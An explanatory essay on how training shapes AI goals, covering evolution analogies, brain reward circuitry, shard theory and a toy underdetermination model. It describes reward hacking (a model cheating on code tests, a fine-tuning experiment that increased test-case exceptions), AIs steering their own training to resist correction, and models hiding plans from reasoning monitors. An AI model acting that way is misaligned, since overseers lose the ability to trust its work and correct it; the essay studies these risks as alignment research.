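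Pope's distinction also changes how to interpret the ice cream example. A child today learns to want ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding. Pope therefore regards ancestral and modern humans as separate training runs, not as one trained system in two environments. This seems right about brains, but it is less decisive about the genome, which selection shaped in one environment and which now builds reward systems in another.

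Payor replied that gradient descent is just as blind as selection. It has no separate values module to adjust and makes whatever small changes improve the score, so it should build up a similar mess. As possible evidence, Payor mentioned that language models easily learn to fill gaps in the middle of a text if they practice it from the start, but are hard to retrain to do it later. This is a fair reason to doubt that training will edit values neatly, but a blind process can still attach behavior to a concept, as the update rule did in the two-concept cartoon.

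In point 15, Yudkowsky anticipated one version of the objection, that gradient descent has "less of an information bottleneck" than natural selection. He accused readers who would say this of giving much more weight to cases that never produced a general intelligence than to the one that did. Pope holds that if we understand what caused evolution's result, and that cause is absent from AI training, we should stop citing evolution in AI forecasts altogether. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* calls this quite a leap, because the same standard would rule out most arguments from precedent.

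By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares also treated the bottleneck as important, but as a reason for more pessimism. *Deep Differences* explains that the results of selection had to fit into a genome of about 750 megabytes. Our ancestors did better if they seemed like good friends, and genes that made them real friends were a simple way to achieve that. Gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of weights, which leaves room for a great many patterns that sound friendly without any real friendship. *Human Values Are Contingent*, also in the supplement, adds that early humans could use their own brains as templates for understanding other people, which may be why we wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. An AI does not start with a humanlike brain that it could use this way.

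This worry is reasonable, and it resembles Andreoletti's account of jailbreaks, but it no longer rests on the precedent of human evolution. If the size of the bottleneck changes which values develop, the human result is weaker evidence about what gradient descent will produce. Wentworth's reuse argument may also apply, since a pretrained network already has a concept of friendship.

Turner, replying to *AGI Ruin* as TurnTrout, proposes the brain's reward system and the values people learn under it as a closer comparison than evolution. Brains, like networks, learn through many small local updates. Brains also differ from networks, but Turner thinks evolution differs more in nearly every respect. His comparison also challenges Yudkowsky's claim that evolution is the only precedent, since billions of people have learned values this way. It doesn't support the hope that a reward will simply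 become the goal, because Turner counts human values as failures to match the brain's own reward.

Turner also doubts that an AI's goals must diverge from the intended ones as its abilities grow. An AI that came to care about bananas early in training would have a reason to steer its later training so that it kept making bananas. Turner admits that this does not prove that such an AI would be safe. The same steering would protect a wrong goal as well as a right one, so a lot would depend on which concept training attached a goal to first.

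### A possibility or a prediction

Consider two views. On the hopeful view, training can attach a goal to the concept it rewards, provided the learner already has that concept. On the skeptical view, designers have no say in what the goal will be. Let $E$ be the fact that humans do not pursue fitness. How far $E$ should shift anyone's opinion depends on how strongly each view predicted it:

$$\frac{P(\text{hopeful}\mid E)}{P(\text{skeptical}\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid\text{hopeful})}{P(E\mid\text{skeptical})}\times\frac{P(\text{hopeful})}{P(\text{skeptical})}$$

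Both views predict $E$. The hopeful view predicts it because ancestral humans had no concept of fitness. If $E$ had a 95% chance under the hopeful view and a 99% chance under the skeptical view, someone who initially gave the hopeful view a 50% chance should lower that to 49% after seeing $E$.

The human case is a counterexample that refutes the assumption that an exact score automatically becomes the goal of whatever it shapes. Yudkowsky aimed point 16 at proposals that make this assumption. An answer under *Natural selection vs gradient descent* uses evolution in the same limited way, as a perfectly fine example of how a trained model need not adopt its reward as a goal or even know what the reward is. Pope's "no evidence" is therefore too strong as a reply to anyone who still makes the assumption. But the human case shows only that a learner's goal can differ from the score that shaped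 it. The prediction that this will happen in AI rests on Yudkowsky's fourth premise, and natural selection provides no test of that premise on learners that already had the right concept.

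## How brains attach innate drives to learned concepts

Turner's closer comparison is the brain's reward system. Most people love their mothers and want others to admire them, and natural selection presumably favored both. But a newborn has no concept of "my mother" or "being admired". Those concepts form later, in neurons that differ from one person to the next. The genome doesn't specify which neurons those will be, so it cannot simply wire them to a feeling of pleasure. Yet the link forms in nearly everyone. If researchers understood how, they would know at least one way to attach a goal to a concept that a learner forms for itself.

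### Turner's inaccessibility argument

In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Turner compares the genome to an AI developer. Suppose developers want an AI to value trees and expect it to learn a humanlike concept of "tree". Before training, they cannot write a program that reads the number of trees from the network's activity, because nobody knows which parts will encode it. Turner thinks the genome faces the same obstacle, since the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, probably starts with random connections. On this view, no gene builds a circuit that fires when and only when a person thinks about death, family or someone of higher status. Genes can build detectors for raw sensory patterns, such as cute faces, because the nerve cells leading from the eye end up in predictable places.

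Concepts may also form in predictable places relative to one another. Turner objects that people blind from birth care about others even though their brains are organized very differently, so a circuit wired to the usual location of "person" would miss the concept. One commenter did not find this decisive, because neuroscientists know so little about how the brain's layout relates to what it computes.

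Turner concludes that at least one of three things is true: the genome solved the problem in a way that AI developers could copy, it solved it in a way they can't, or it cannot directly access most interesting concepts. Turner favors the third. Turner first gave a 4% chance that the genome accesses several interesting mental events, raised it to 8% after talking with the researcher Richard Ngo, and then lowered it to 3%, partly because of a 1950s argument that chicks' supposedly innate pecking develops from movements they make inside the egg.

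Several commenters on Turner's post thought evolution had found ways around the obstacle. One described *proxy matching*, in which a crude innate detector fires at roughly the right times and a learned concept gradually takes over. A chick's detector might respond to any large moving thing nearby, which is nearly always a parent. Turner replied that this works only for things an animal can sense directly, and could not think of a crude signal that would reliably pick out "someone is cheating me".

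Another commenter suggested that the genome could specify a concept through examples, as in Byrnes's power outlet case. The brain would find the neurons that respond most strongly to a few innate patterns. For death, the patterns might be what follows serious illness and what resembles dreamless sleep. A defender of Turner's view answered that children often have to learn from adults that death is bad and isn't a long sleep. People can also work out that death is bad because it would prevent everything else they want.

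A third critic pointed out that animals had elaborate circuits for managing hunger and danger long before the cortex evolved. The cortex learns partly by predicting signals from inside the body, so a concept such as "armed stranger" becomes tied to fear as it forms. Turner agreed that the post should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that this mechanism gives the genome access to abstract concepts.

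Both sides accept that genes supply crude signals and that learning connects these signals to concepts. They disagree about how far this process extends and whether it counts as access to the concepts. One commenter called "directly specified" ill-defined and proposed asking instead how much a person's values change when their genes change, and how much they change when their environment does.

Genes clearly have some effect on what people value, as the behavior-genetic critique *The heritability of human values* stresses. But Turner points out that mathematical ability is probably heritable too, even though evolution is unlikely to have built a circuit for it, since our ancestors had little use for it. Genes could produce such differences between people by adjusting how parts of the brain learn. A reply to the critique adds that humans have only about 25,000 genes but about 100 trillion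 synapses, the connections between neurons. Innate reward circuitry must therefore be far simpler than an adult's desires.

### Byrnes's two systems

Byrnes has spent years studying how the brain attaches innate drives to learned concepts. His series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, which he began in 2022 and still revises, divides the brain into two parts. The *Learning Subsystem* includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume. Its outputs are useless at first. The *Steering Subsystem*, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, contains innate circuits that trigger reactions and send training signals to the Learning Subsystem.

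Each system needs its own sensory processing. A dark shape expanding overhead often means that a bird is diving at a mouse, and mice apparently have a brainstem circuit that detects such shapes and makes the mouse run. Neurons in the mouse's visual cortex may also learn to recognize diving birds, but the genome could not have wired them to the escape circuit, because their location depends on what the mouse has seen.

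The innate detectors are crude. Byrnes's example in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* is a human spider detector that responds to something like skittering movement, so it misses motionless spiders and reacts to centipedes. When it fires, it triggers a jolt of arousal, which also trains what Byrnes calls a *short-term predictor*. The predictor receives the activity of many learned concepts and adjusts its connections until it can predict the jolt from them.

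A standard learning rule shows how this could work. Let $x_i$ be how active concept $i$ is, $w_i$ the strength of its connection to the predictor, and $s$ the innate signal. The predictor's output is $\hat y=\sum_i w_i x_i$, and each connection changes by

$$\Delta w_i=\eta\, g\,(s-\hat y)\,x_i$$

Here $\eta$ is again the step size and $g$ is a switch that turns learning on (1) or off (0). Suppose a spider repeatedly appears in the corner of a basement, and each time $s=1$. The person is mostly thinking about the spider, so "spider" has an activity of 2 and "corner" an activity of 1. The connections start at zero and settle at 0.4 and 0.2. Afterward, thinking about a spider produces 80% of the original reaction, and thinking about the corner produces 20%.

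Both concepts predict the jolt equally well in this example, and attention determines which one gets most of the fear. Byrnes thinks that when the innate spider detector fires, it also pulls attention toward the spider, so someone who was daydreaming about Taylor Swift does not learn to fear her. A critic objected that people should still come to fear everything else present, such as a companion or the fabric they were wearing. Byrnes replied that attention shifts around ten times a second, so fewer things are active at the crucial moment than one might think.

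The predictor can then set off the reaction by itself. Someone who hears "there's a spider behind you" feels a jolt without seeing anything. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes explains that this learned response feeds into the reward, so even the thought of a spider carries a penalty and the person keeps avoiding spiders. If only seeing a spider felt bad, the person could feel better by closing their eyes, and would eventually learn that unseen spiders are fine.

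This resolves Turner's puzzle for spiders. The genome only has to wire up the detector, the predictor and the reaction, which can all have predictable locations. Learning then connects the predictor to the concept, wherever that is.

### Chicks, salt and poisoned flavors

Filial imprinting, in which a young bird attaches itself to a parent, is a simple natural case. According to Byrnes's chapter on social instincts, a gosling imprints on something it sees 13 to 16 hours after hatching, usually its mother, though it can be a boot or a box. Byrnes suggests that a crude detector of motherlike objects trains a predictor during those hours, and that the predictor then permanently stops learning. He considers this plausible but says he hasn't read the research deeply.

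Experiments on chicks by Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and their colleagues fit this division of labor. Chicks that had never seen a hen came to prefer a stuffed one to an artificial object. A stuffed hen with its parts scrambled also attracted them, as long as its head and neck were intact. Damaging a small region of the forebrain impaired the chicks' learned preferences for particular objects but spared this innate one. The innate preference usually leads a chick to imprint on its mother, but someone who controls what the chick sees can make it imprint on something else. The chick learns what its mother looks like while becoming attached to her, so imprinting does not show value attaching to an existing concept.

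Salt experiments come closer to that. In *A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats*, researchers confined rats on alternate days in two distinct compartments, one with salt solution to drink and the other with water. They then removed the drinks and let the rats choose between the compartments. Rats short of sodium preferred the salt compartment, and normal rats preferred the water compartment. When the researchers reversed which rats were short of sodium, the preferences reversed too.

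Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge of the University of Michigan ran a more striking version, which Byrnes discusses in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024). Their rats had never lacked salt. Whenever a certain lever appeared, a device squirted intensely salty water into their mouths, and they learned to avoid the lever. The researchers then depleted the rats of salt and brought the lever back without the water. The rats approached it at once, even though it had previously come only with water they disliked.

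A policy gradient could not have produced this change by itself. Every earlier encounter with the lever had been unpleasant, so rewarding and punishing the rats' past actions would have taught them to stay away. Instead, they had learned that the lever meant salt, and salt became valuable when their bodies needed it. Byrnes's framework can explain this if a predictor forecasts the taste and the Steering Subsystem evaluates how good that taste would be now. Recordings of dopamine neurons, which help signal reward, show such a switch for salt itself. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, the taste of salt lowered these neurons' activity below its usual level in normal rats, but in depleted rats it produced larger peaks than those for sugar.

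These results show that an animal can start to want something through an association it already has, with no further training on the cue. How widely this applies is less clear. The researchers who recorded the neurons know of no food other than salt that can either punish or reward depending on the body's needs. Byrnes also contrasts the lever experiment with others in which rats apparently had to experience a reward in their new bodily state before they changed their behavior.

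Conditioned taste aversion shows that innate wiring can also favor one rival cue over another. A rat that falls ill after tasting a new flavor will avoid that flavor, even if the illness comes hours later. The psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling had rats drink flavored water while a light flashed and a clicker sounded. They made some of the rats ill and gave others electric shocks. The rats that had been ill avoided the flavor, and the shocked rats avoided the light and noise.

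The flavor and the light had accompanied the illness equally often, so the rats' experience didn't favor either one. Their innate wiring linked illness to tastes and pain to sights and sounds. A developer who could similarly restrict a training signal to certain representations would have some control over which concept acquired the value. Rats also develop weaker aversions to familiar flavors, so already having a concept doesn't always make it easier to attach a new value to it.

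### From spiders to admiration

No smell or shape marks the fact that someone admires you. Byrnes's proposed explanation builds on the same parts:

1. Innate detectors respond to faces, voices and other signs of people. A predictor trained on them learns to respond to the mere thought of a person.
2. Another predictor has learned which concepts accompany the thinker's own pleasure or displeasure.
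3. When someone notices another person, say Zoe, their attention briefly leaves their own bodily feelings. For a fraction of a second, the second predictor responds to how Zoe seems to feel.
4. If an innate setting marks Zoe as a friend, her pleasure feels good. If it marks her as an enemy, her pleasure feels bad. The reaction is stronger when the encounter seems important.

Steps 1 to 4 would produce compassion and spite. They would also produce a desire for admiration, because the circuit fires most strongly when Zoe makes eye contact with someone or calls their name. She is usually thinking about that person at those moments, so the reward mostly comes when she is pleased *with them*. The genome would therefore not need a detector for admiration.

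This answer is still mostly a hypothesis. Byrnes calls the division of the brain, the crude detectors and the short-term predictors "rock-solid", but describes the particular social circuits as speculative and oversimplified at best. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he says his armchair hypothesizing still needs experimental data. The animal experiments support the general idea that innate signals can attach to learned things, but they don't test whether people come to want admiration this way.

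If Byrnes is right, the same circuit can attach to different concepts in different people. Someone who barely reacts to a voice across the room, but reacts strongly to eye contact, would mostly get rewards when others are thinking about them. That person would grow up caring more about admiration than about other people's welfare. Byrnes suggests that many autistic people instead respond readily to people in the background but find eye contact overwhelming, and so develop a comparatively weak desire for admiration.

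In the discussion of Turner's post, Pope, who sided with Turner, took some encouragement from how much people vary in altruism. The most altruistic of 1,024 randomly chosen people would be far more altruistic than the typical person. Picking out that person takes only 10 bits of information, since $2^{10}=1{,}024$, so Pope inferred that modest changes to genes and upbringing could make people much more caring. A commenter objected that variation helps only if the starting population is already fairly good, since picking among random minds would probably not yield a good one. This objection seems right, and it makes the human case less reassuring for a developer who has not yet found a training process that usually works.

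### How learned values can outlast their signals

Further training can correct a value or ruin it. Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) describes a hypothetical AI that keeps adjusting its desires to match its reward. If the reward depends on human approval, the AI may come to want approval by any means, including kidnapping the raters' families. Byrnes calls this *over-sculpting*. Stopping the adjustments early avoids that problem but leaves the AI with whatever desires it happened to acquire first, which he calls *under-sculpting*.

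Byrnes thinks brains avoid some of this by switching off particular kinds of learning in particular situations. He imagines being offered a bubble tea for his wife in exchange for destroying a planet of happy aliens, so far away that no one would ever find out. He would refuse, even though the aliens have no faces or voices that could trigger his innate detectors. No detector fires, so $s=0$ in the learning rule above. If learning stayed on, each thought of a distant person would weaken the predictor's response until people stopped caring about anyone out of sight. Setting $g=0$ switches learning off, so the predictor keeps what it learned from people nearby and still responds to such thoughts.

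A value can also persist because the prediction produces the signal it predicts. If the thought of a spider triggers the full jolt of arousal, the signal matches the prediction, so $s-\hat y=0$ and the predictor doesn't change. The writer Scott Alexander calls this kind of self-sustaining reaction a *trapped prior*. It could explain why a phobia can survive thousands of encounters with harmless spiders. Pausing updates therefore preserves mistaken reactions as well as compassion.

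People also protect their values deliberately. Many refuse to try an addictive drug to avoid becoming addicted, even though the experience would produce a large innate reward. Some alcoholics take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, so that their rewards match what they have decided to want. Byrnes considers this the clearest example of a learner whose goals differ from its reward. We tend to approve because we sympathize with the person. A developer would be less likely to approve of Turner's banana-loving AI, which also steers its own training to protect its values.

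In *Evidentialism about Reward* (2026), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx interprets such cases differently. On his account, innate signals are evidence about what is valuable, much as signals from the eye are evidence about distance, and people try to obtain the value rather than the signal. This would explain why someone can want a donut less after reading how many calories it has. But the account does not guarantee that people will learn good values, because the signal may track sugar when what matters is healthy eating.

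### Differences from fine-tuning

A brain receives reward signals throughout its life, including while its concepts are forming. A language model usually learns most of its concepts in pretraining and is rewarded for its behavior only later. Pope told Daniel Filan in a 2023 interview that it would be absurd for an animal's reward circuitry to switch on only after childhood. He pointed to research that mixes human preferences into pretraining, which makes language model training more like learning in the brain.

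Continuing signals also help people extend their values to new situations. Byrnes argues that when people ask whether some strange future would be "human flourishing", they imagine it from different angles and see how they feel. The concept seems to extend well because people keep consulting their innate reactions. An AI with the same concept but no such reactions might extend it in ways we would find blatantly wrong. A commenter answered that Claude Opus already reasons about fairly unfamiliar moral cases using intuitions from pretraining and fine-tuning, and saw no clear reason why such intuitions couldn't be good enough. Byrnes replied to a similar point that these cases are less unfamiliar than they look, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it.

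In Byrnes's model, the brain has many predictors, each with its own innate signal and inputs, whereas reward fine-tuning usually combines its ratings into one number that can alter any of the weights being trained. Human rewards can also depend on thoughts, so a person can feel guilty about a lie that nobody discovers, but a rater sees only the model's output and cannot penalize a deception that goes unnoticed. Byrnes therefore doubts Wentworth's hope that the intended concept will be the easier one to learn. He expects the learner to acquire "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", because a learner that gets caught can immediately see that the other person is annoyed.

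In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes attributes 99% of what language models do to imitating what a person would write in similar circumstances. A newborn has to learn compassion from faces, voices and its own feelings, but a pretrained model can already produce a compassionate person's words before it receives any reward. Fine-tuning can make those words more likely, perhaps without anything like an innate face detector. Byrnes expects this advantage over brains to shrink in future AIs that act mainly on their own plans.

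## Shard theory's account of what reward does

A developer who fine-tunes a pretrained model has to predict what each reward will do to the concepts the model has already learned. Turner and Pope's shard theory offers an explanation of reward's effects in both people and AIs. A *shard* is a learned influence on decisions that is active in certain contexts. Someone who wants pretzels only when they walk past a bag of them has a pretzel shard. The theory holds that a person's values are a collection of shards, and that an AI's would be too.

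### Reward as a tool for shaping

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner disputes many researchers' expectation that a capable AI trained on reward would end up wanting reward. Turner's test is whether an agent rewarded for eating pizza would reliably choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. An agent that would is a *reward optimizer*. Turner expects most trained agents to choose the pizza.

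In policy gradient training, reward is a number in the formula that updates the weights. The network doesn't have to receive that number as an input, represent it or want it. Turner imagines a person who presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led the robot to recognize the trash and carry it to the can. If the robot later learns what the button does, it could press the button itself, but its training has made it inclined to tidy, not to press buttons. Pressing would also train it to press more and tidy less, so a robot that wants to tidy has a reason to leave the button alone. Pope adds that the robot might still seize the button to stop anyone else from changing its values.

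Turner accepts that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but argues that it selects just as strongly for everything that always accompanies reward. If the rewarded goal is always the only red object around, for example, training also selects for reaching red objects. Selection alone therefore gives no reason to expect the agent's goal to be reward rather than one of these other concepts.

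Some reinforcement learning algorithms provably arrive at the behavior that earns the most reward, but the proofs assume that the learner explores thoroughly. A real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. If the proofs applied to people, Turner notes, everyone would eventually seek out an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world.

In 2023 Turner limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly instead of predicting where each action leads and choosing the best outcome. Turner also makes the broader claim that whenever an algorithm uses reward to compute updates, we should think of the reward as a tool for shaping the network, not as a measure of how good an outcome is.

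### One update, concept by concept

Suppose a robot's network already represents "diamond", "shiny object" and "approval". The robot sees a diamond and is equally likely to approach it or stay put. Approaching earns a reward of 1 and staying earns 0, so the average reward is 0.5.

As in the earlier two-concept cartoon, each concept has a weight in the robot's decisions. Call it the concept's pull, and let all three pulls start at zero. The diamond is in plain view, so approaching it activates "diamond" at 2 and "shiny object" at 1. The network isn't representing its trainer at all, so "approval" is at 0. Staying put activates none of them. With a step size of 1, each pull grows by

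$$0.5 \times (1-0.5) \times \text{activity}$$

"Diamond" gains 0.5, "shiny object" gains 0.25 and "approval" gains nothing, even if the trainer gave the reward because they approved.

All three pulls were zero when the robot moved, so none of these concepts caused the movement. Two of them gained pull simply because they were active. Turner's essay originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it, but according to a November 2022 correction, this isn't true in general. In the corrected version, reward makes certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations.

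The example also shows why early rewards matter. Once the robot approaches diamonds 99% of the time, the reward barely exceeds the average, and each pull grows by only about 0.01 times the concept's activity. If "approval" first becomes active at this point, with an activity of 2, its pull grows by 0.02 per update, whereas the pull of "diamond" grew by 0.5 in its first update. Shard theory's core claim about pretrained models is that early rewards tie decisions to concepts the network already has, and later training builds on those ties. Turner suspects that networks also learn more easily when they can extend ideas they already use, much as a person who runs from wolves might start running from all large furry animals after a frightening encounter with a bear.

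Pretraining can also supply the wrong concepts. In 2022 Turner asked why a young agent would connect putting away trash with getting reward, rather than with, say, the blue wall of the room it was in. In 2025 Turner added a note admitting to having missed that pretraining would make thoughts about reward available from the start, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce them. In the example, "approval" would have gained as much as "diamond" if it had started with an activity of 2. A ready-made concept of approval also closed Wentworth's window.

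### Turner's case against inner and outer alignment

Turner used this account to argue against dividing alignment into an outer and an inner problem. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) describes a three-step strategy: write a loss that captures what we want almost perfectly, train the AI on it, and get the AI to care only about that loss. Turner thinks the first and third steps are both extremely hard and unnecessary.

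The problem with the first step is that an AI that cares about a grader's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce, rather than about diamonds, has a reason to look for plans that fool the grader. Turner is 95% confident that such plans exist for any grader of real-world tasks, because there are so many possible plans and a superintelligent AI would be searching through them. Developers would then be building an AI that tries to fool the grader while also trying to make the grader hard to fool. An AI that cares about diamonds themselves has no reason to fool the grader, because a plan that only looks good would leave it with fewer diamonds.

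Turner argues against the third step using examples of human behavior. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is not pursuing whatever sets off his reward circuitry. Turner contrasts him with a woman whose doctors gave her an electrode in the brain to relieve chronic pain. Turning up the current felt extremely good, and over two years she neglected her family and her hygiene and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust it. Turner concludes that a developer who insists on a perfect match between goal and reward rules out the only process known to have produced human values. He treats this as modest evidence, worth about one bit, which would double the odds in favor of his alternative.

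That alternative is to choose rewards for their effects on the network. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may first give it treats for lifting its front paws, as a step toward standing. Turner compares the loss to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. The AI also doesn't need to have a single perfect goal. An AI that cares about both people and paperclips might protect people and make paperclips, provided it cares about people strongly enough.

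The designer's task looks less hopeless if the loss doesn't have to be perfect, but it still requires knowing which rewards produce which values. Turner calls this the central problem of alignment. In an imagined debate at the end of the essay, an opponent points out that developers can control reward functions far better than shards, and Turner agrees. Turner also doubts that researchers will have, in time, a theory precise enough to predict that a given fine-tuning task will connect a network's main decisions to its concept of diamonds. The essay explains well how behavior comes to depend on a concept, but it offers mostly hope that designers can choose the concept.

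### A story about diamonds

Turner's most detailed attempt to justify that hope is an imagined training run that produces an AI that makes lots of diamonds. Diamonds stand in for human values because they are much simpler. The AI in the story kills everyone, which Turner doesn't count as a failure, since the only question is whether it ends up with the intended goal. The training goes roughly like this:

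1. Developers pretrain a network and teach it to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom are looking for diamonds. The network learns the concept "diamond".
2. They reward the robot for approaching diamonds and penalize it for approaching other things, such as a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object.
3. They set harder tasks, such as mazes and chess games, with a diamond at the end of each. Every task builds some shards of its own, but the diamond shard grows most because diamonds are always present.
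4. The AI comes to understand its own training and, like Turner's banana-loving AI, protects the goal it already has.

The penalties in step 2 give the designer some control. Suppose the robot from the earlier example meets a sapphire, which activates "shiny object" at 1 and "diamond" at 0. It approaches with a probability of about 56%. If approaching now earns −1 and staying earns 0, one penalty reduces the pull of "shiny object" from 0.25 to about 0.004 and leaves the pull of "diamond" at 0.5.

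Turner would do this early, before the network knows enough about its training to behave well just to avoid being changed. Developers could also check which internal features a diamond activates, then design trials in which only "diamond" gives the right answer every time. But they can only design trials against rival concepts they have thought of or can find inside the network.

Soares replied that this training would not produce a general intelligence, because a robot trained only around diamonds would never learn to think well. Once developers add tasks that require thinking, he argued, the rewards also promote other internal goals, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently.

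The update rule supports this objection. The robot usually fails in an unfamiliar maze, so a success there earns far more reward than average and the updates become large again. They strengthen everything that was active during the success. Turner expects some of this, and the AI in the story also acquires weaker shards for power, games, reward and human approval. He expects the diamond shard to dominate because diamonds appear in every task, but good memory and an interest in how things work would also help in nearly every task.

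Soares also expects the AI to learn values that only resemble valuing diamonds, such as a liking for glittering things, for stones cut in a certain style, or for being close to diamonds rather than for diamonds existing. Turner asked why these would replace a diamond shard rather than form alongside one. Turner agreed that failing to form the right shard is one of the main ways the story could go wrong, but thought fairly simple measures would probably prevent it.

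Soares's last worry is about how the AI will resolve conflicts among its values when it reflects on them. Most people probably couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one, but some could drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who notices the inconsistency might decide to care more about distant people, or less about people nearby. The stronger feeling doesn't always win. A person may love mocking their opponents and feel only slightly uneasy about it, yet side with the unease after thinking it over.

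In Turner's story, the shards bargain and settle on a stable set of goals in which diamonds dominate. Soares sees no argument for that outcome. Turner lists a related problem as unsolved. An AI that wants to be near diamonds may discover that it is a program spread across a server farm rather than a robot, and "near" has no clear meaning for such a program. Penalizing sapphires early in training does little to determine how an AI will handle such discoveries.

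They also disagree about what would count as success. Turner only wants an AI that makes a great many diamonds, among other things. Soares says the original puzzle asked for an AI that definitely maximizes diamonds, because solving it would teach researchers how to aim an AI at a target. He also doubts that Turner's modest version would work, since whatever best satisfies a mix of goals that are close to diamond-making but not quite it probably contains little diamond. For human values, the equivalent question is whether an AI with many goals, only some of them good, would leave room for people.

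### When reward becomes the target after all

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that the essay's claim fails even for policy gradients, because a simple training method can produce a more sophisticated learner. Gwern's example is a choice between two levers, where only the left one gives a reward. A basic network with no inputs learns to pull the left lever. If the reward moves to the right lever after training ends, the network keeps pulling the left one forever.

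Suppose a network with a memory receives its past rewards as input, and the rewarded lever changes from time to time during training. After training, with its weights frozen, the network pulls the wrong lever about five times after a change and then switches to the right one. The same kind of update has produced a network that follows the reward from one lever to the other.

This refutes any claim that policy gradients never produce reward optimizers, but it is weaker evidence about how often they do. The network receives its rewards as input, and only the rewards indicate which lever is correct. There is no separate task, like eating pizza, that it could pursue instead. Turner's test needs a case where doing the task and getting the reward require different actions.

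Planning systems are another candidate for pursuing reward. The Go program AlphaGo simulates many continuations of a game and favors moves with a high estimated chance of winning, and winning is what its training rewarded. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximize reward, would seize control of its reward. But Turner doesn't expect the same from a system that searches using a neural network's estimates, because such a system pursues what the network learned to value. One commenter who had researched dopamine and human decision-making disagreed, arguing that people do pursue reward, but badly, and that a smarter planner would do it better.

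*Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) takes the older view of language models too, that a trained model maximizes reward because training makes it do so. On this view, if developers add a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and penalizes bad intentions, the monitor becomes part of the reward, and the model will exploit the monitor's mistakes as well. Good behavior then lasts only until training produces behavior that scores higher.

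Turner's account also predicts that a model will repeat an exploit that has earned reward. The disagreement is about what the model does where no such exploit has ever earned reward, which researchers later tested on OpenAI's o3. Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed *Reward is not the optimization target* favorably, later clarified that reward-seeking is compatible with the essay. Järviniemi considers various forms of reward-seeking very likely and cites Claude Sonnet 3.7, which cheated on the tests for its code. On this reading, the lasting point of Turner's essay is that reward doesn't become the goal *by definition*, so anyone who expects it to must explain why.

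### Right answers with the wrong reasoning

If reward strengthens whatever was active, then rewarding only good answers could still teach a bad habit. Ariana Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested this with GPT-4o-mini. They gave it programming problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, a program would need a special exception for the wrong one, which they counted as a hack. The experiment had three steps:

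1. They instructed the model to pass the tests even if that meant adding exceptions, and warned that it would otherwise get no reward. It hacked 28% of the time.
2. They sampled ten answers per problem and kept only answers without hacks. An AI judge did most of the filtering, and Azarbal caught two or three hacks that it had missed. This left 146 examples.
3. They fine-tuned the model to imitate these answers, but removed the instruction that had encouraged hacking.

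On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked significantly more often than before training, even though it had trained only on honest answers. When the instruction stayed in place during training, the model hacked less than before.

The training answers included the model's written reasoning. Half of these passages mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. In one problem, the model had to find the smallest of three numbers, and a test gave 20 as the smallest of 10, 20 and 0. The model noticed the error and considered adding an exception, but then wrote the correct program. Fine-tuning taught it to imitate its reasoning about how to pass the faulty test, along with the correct program.

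To test whether the answers carried hidden patterns that only GPT-4o-mini would pick up, Azarbal and colleagues also trained other OpenAI models on the same answers. GPT-4o hacked more afterward, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often to begin with, hacked less. But every model hacked more than it did when trained with the instruction left in, so hidden patterns can't be the whole explanation. If the two GPT-4.1 models already thought about hacking, the main thing they had left to learn was the honest ending, which would explain why they hacked less.

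Turner called the result a win for the idea that reward reinforces earlier computations. Some commenters were less impressed. One pointed out that researchers had discussed models that score well for the wrong reasons long before 2022. Another distinguished a line of reasoning from the computation that produces it. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to write the same words, but it may do this by strengthening a different computation from the one that first produced them.

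This distinction limits what the experiment can show. The model was trained to imitate text that included the reasoning, so its picking up that reasoning is not very surprising. A harder test of Turner's idea would train on the programs alone and check whether hacking still increased. Azarbal agreed that this test would be valuable. The team had found the effect only in these coding problems and a multiple-choice version of them, and thought the effect was almost certainly not why leading models hack today.

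Still, the result matters to a developer who wants to attach a model's behavior to honesty. Rewarding only honest answers isn't enough if the model reached some of them while planning to cheat. Many researchers avoid fixing this by penalizing suspicious reasoning, because the model may learn to hide its plans instead of giving them up.

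## A small model in which two motives earn the same reward

A developer who scores only a model's finished answer can't tell why the model gave it. An honest motive and a flattering one earn the same reward whenever they lead to the same answer, so something other than the reward must determine which one the model learns.

### What the loss leaves open

Take two networks, $f$ and $g$, that give the same output on every one of $n$ training inputs. The loss averages a score $\ell$ over those outputs:

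$$L(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)$$

Since $f(x_i)=g(x_i)$ for every $i$, we have $L(f)=L(g)$, and the average rewards are also equal. This *underdetermination* argument holds however carefully the developer designs $\ell$. If honesty and pleasing people lead to the same answers on all the training data, then which motive ends up guiding the network can depend only on its starting point, its architecture, the update rule and chance.

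The argument compares networks after training, so it doesn't show which one training is likely to reach. Two concepts can give the same loss and still grow at different speeds during training, as in the earlier two-concept cartoon.

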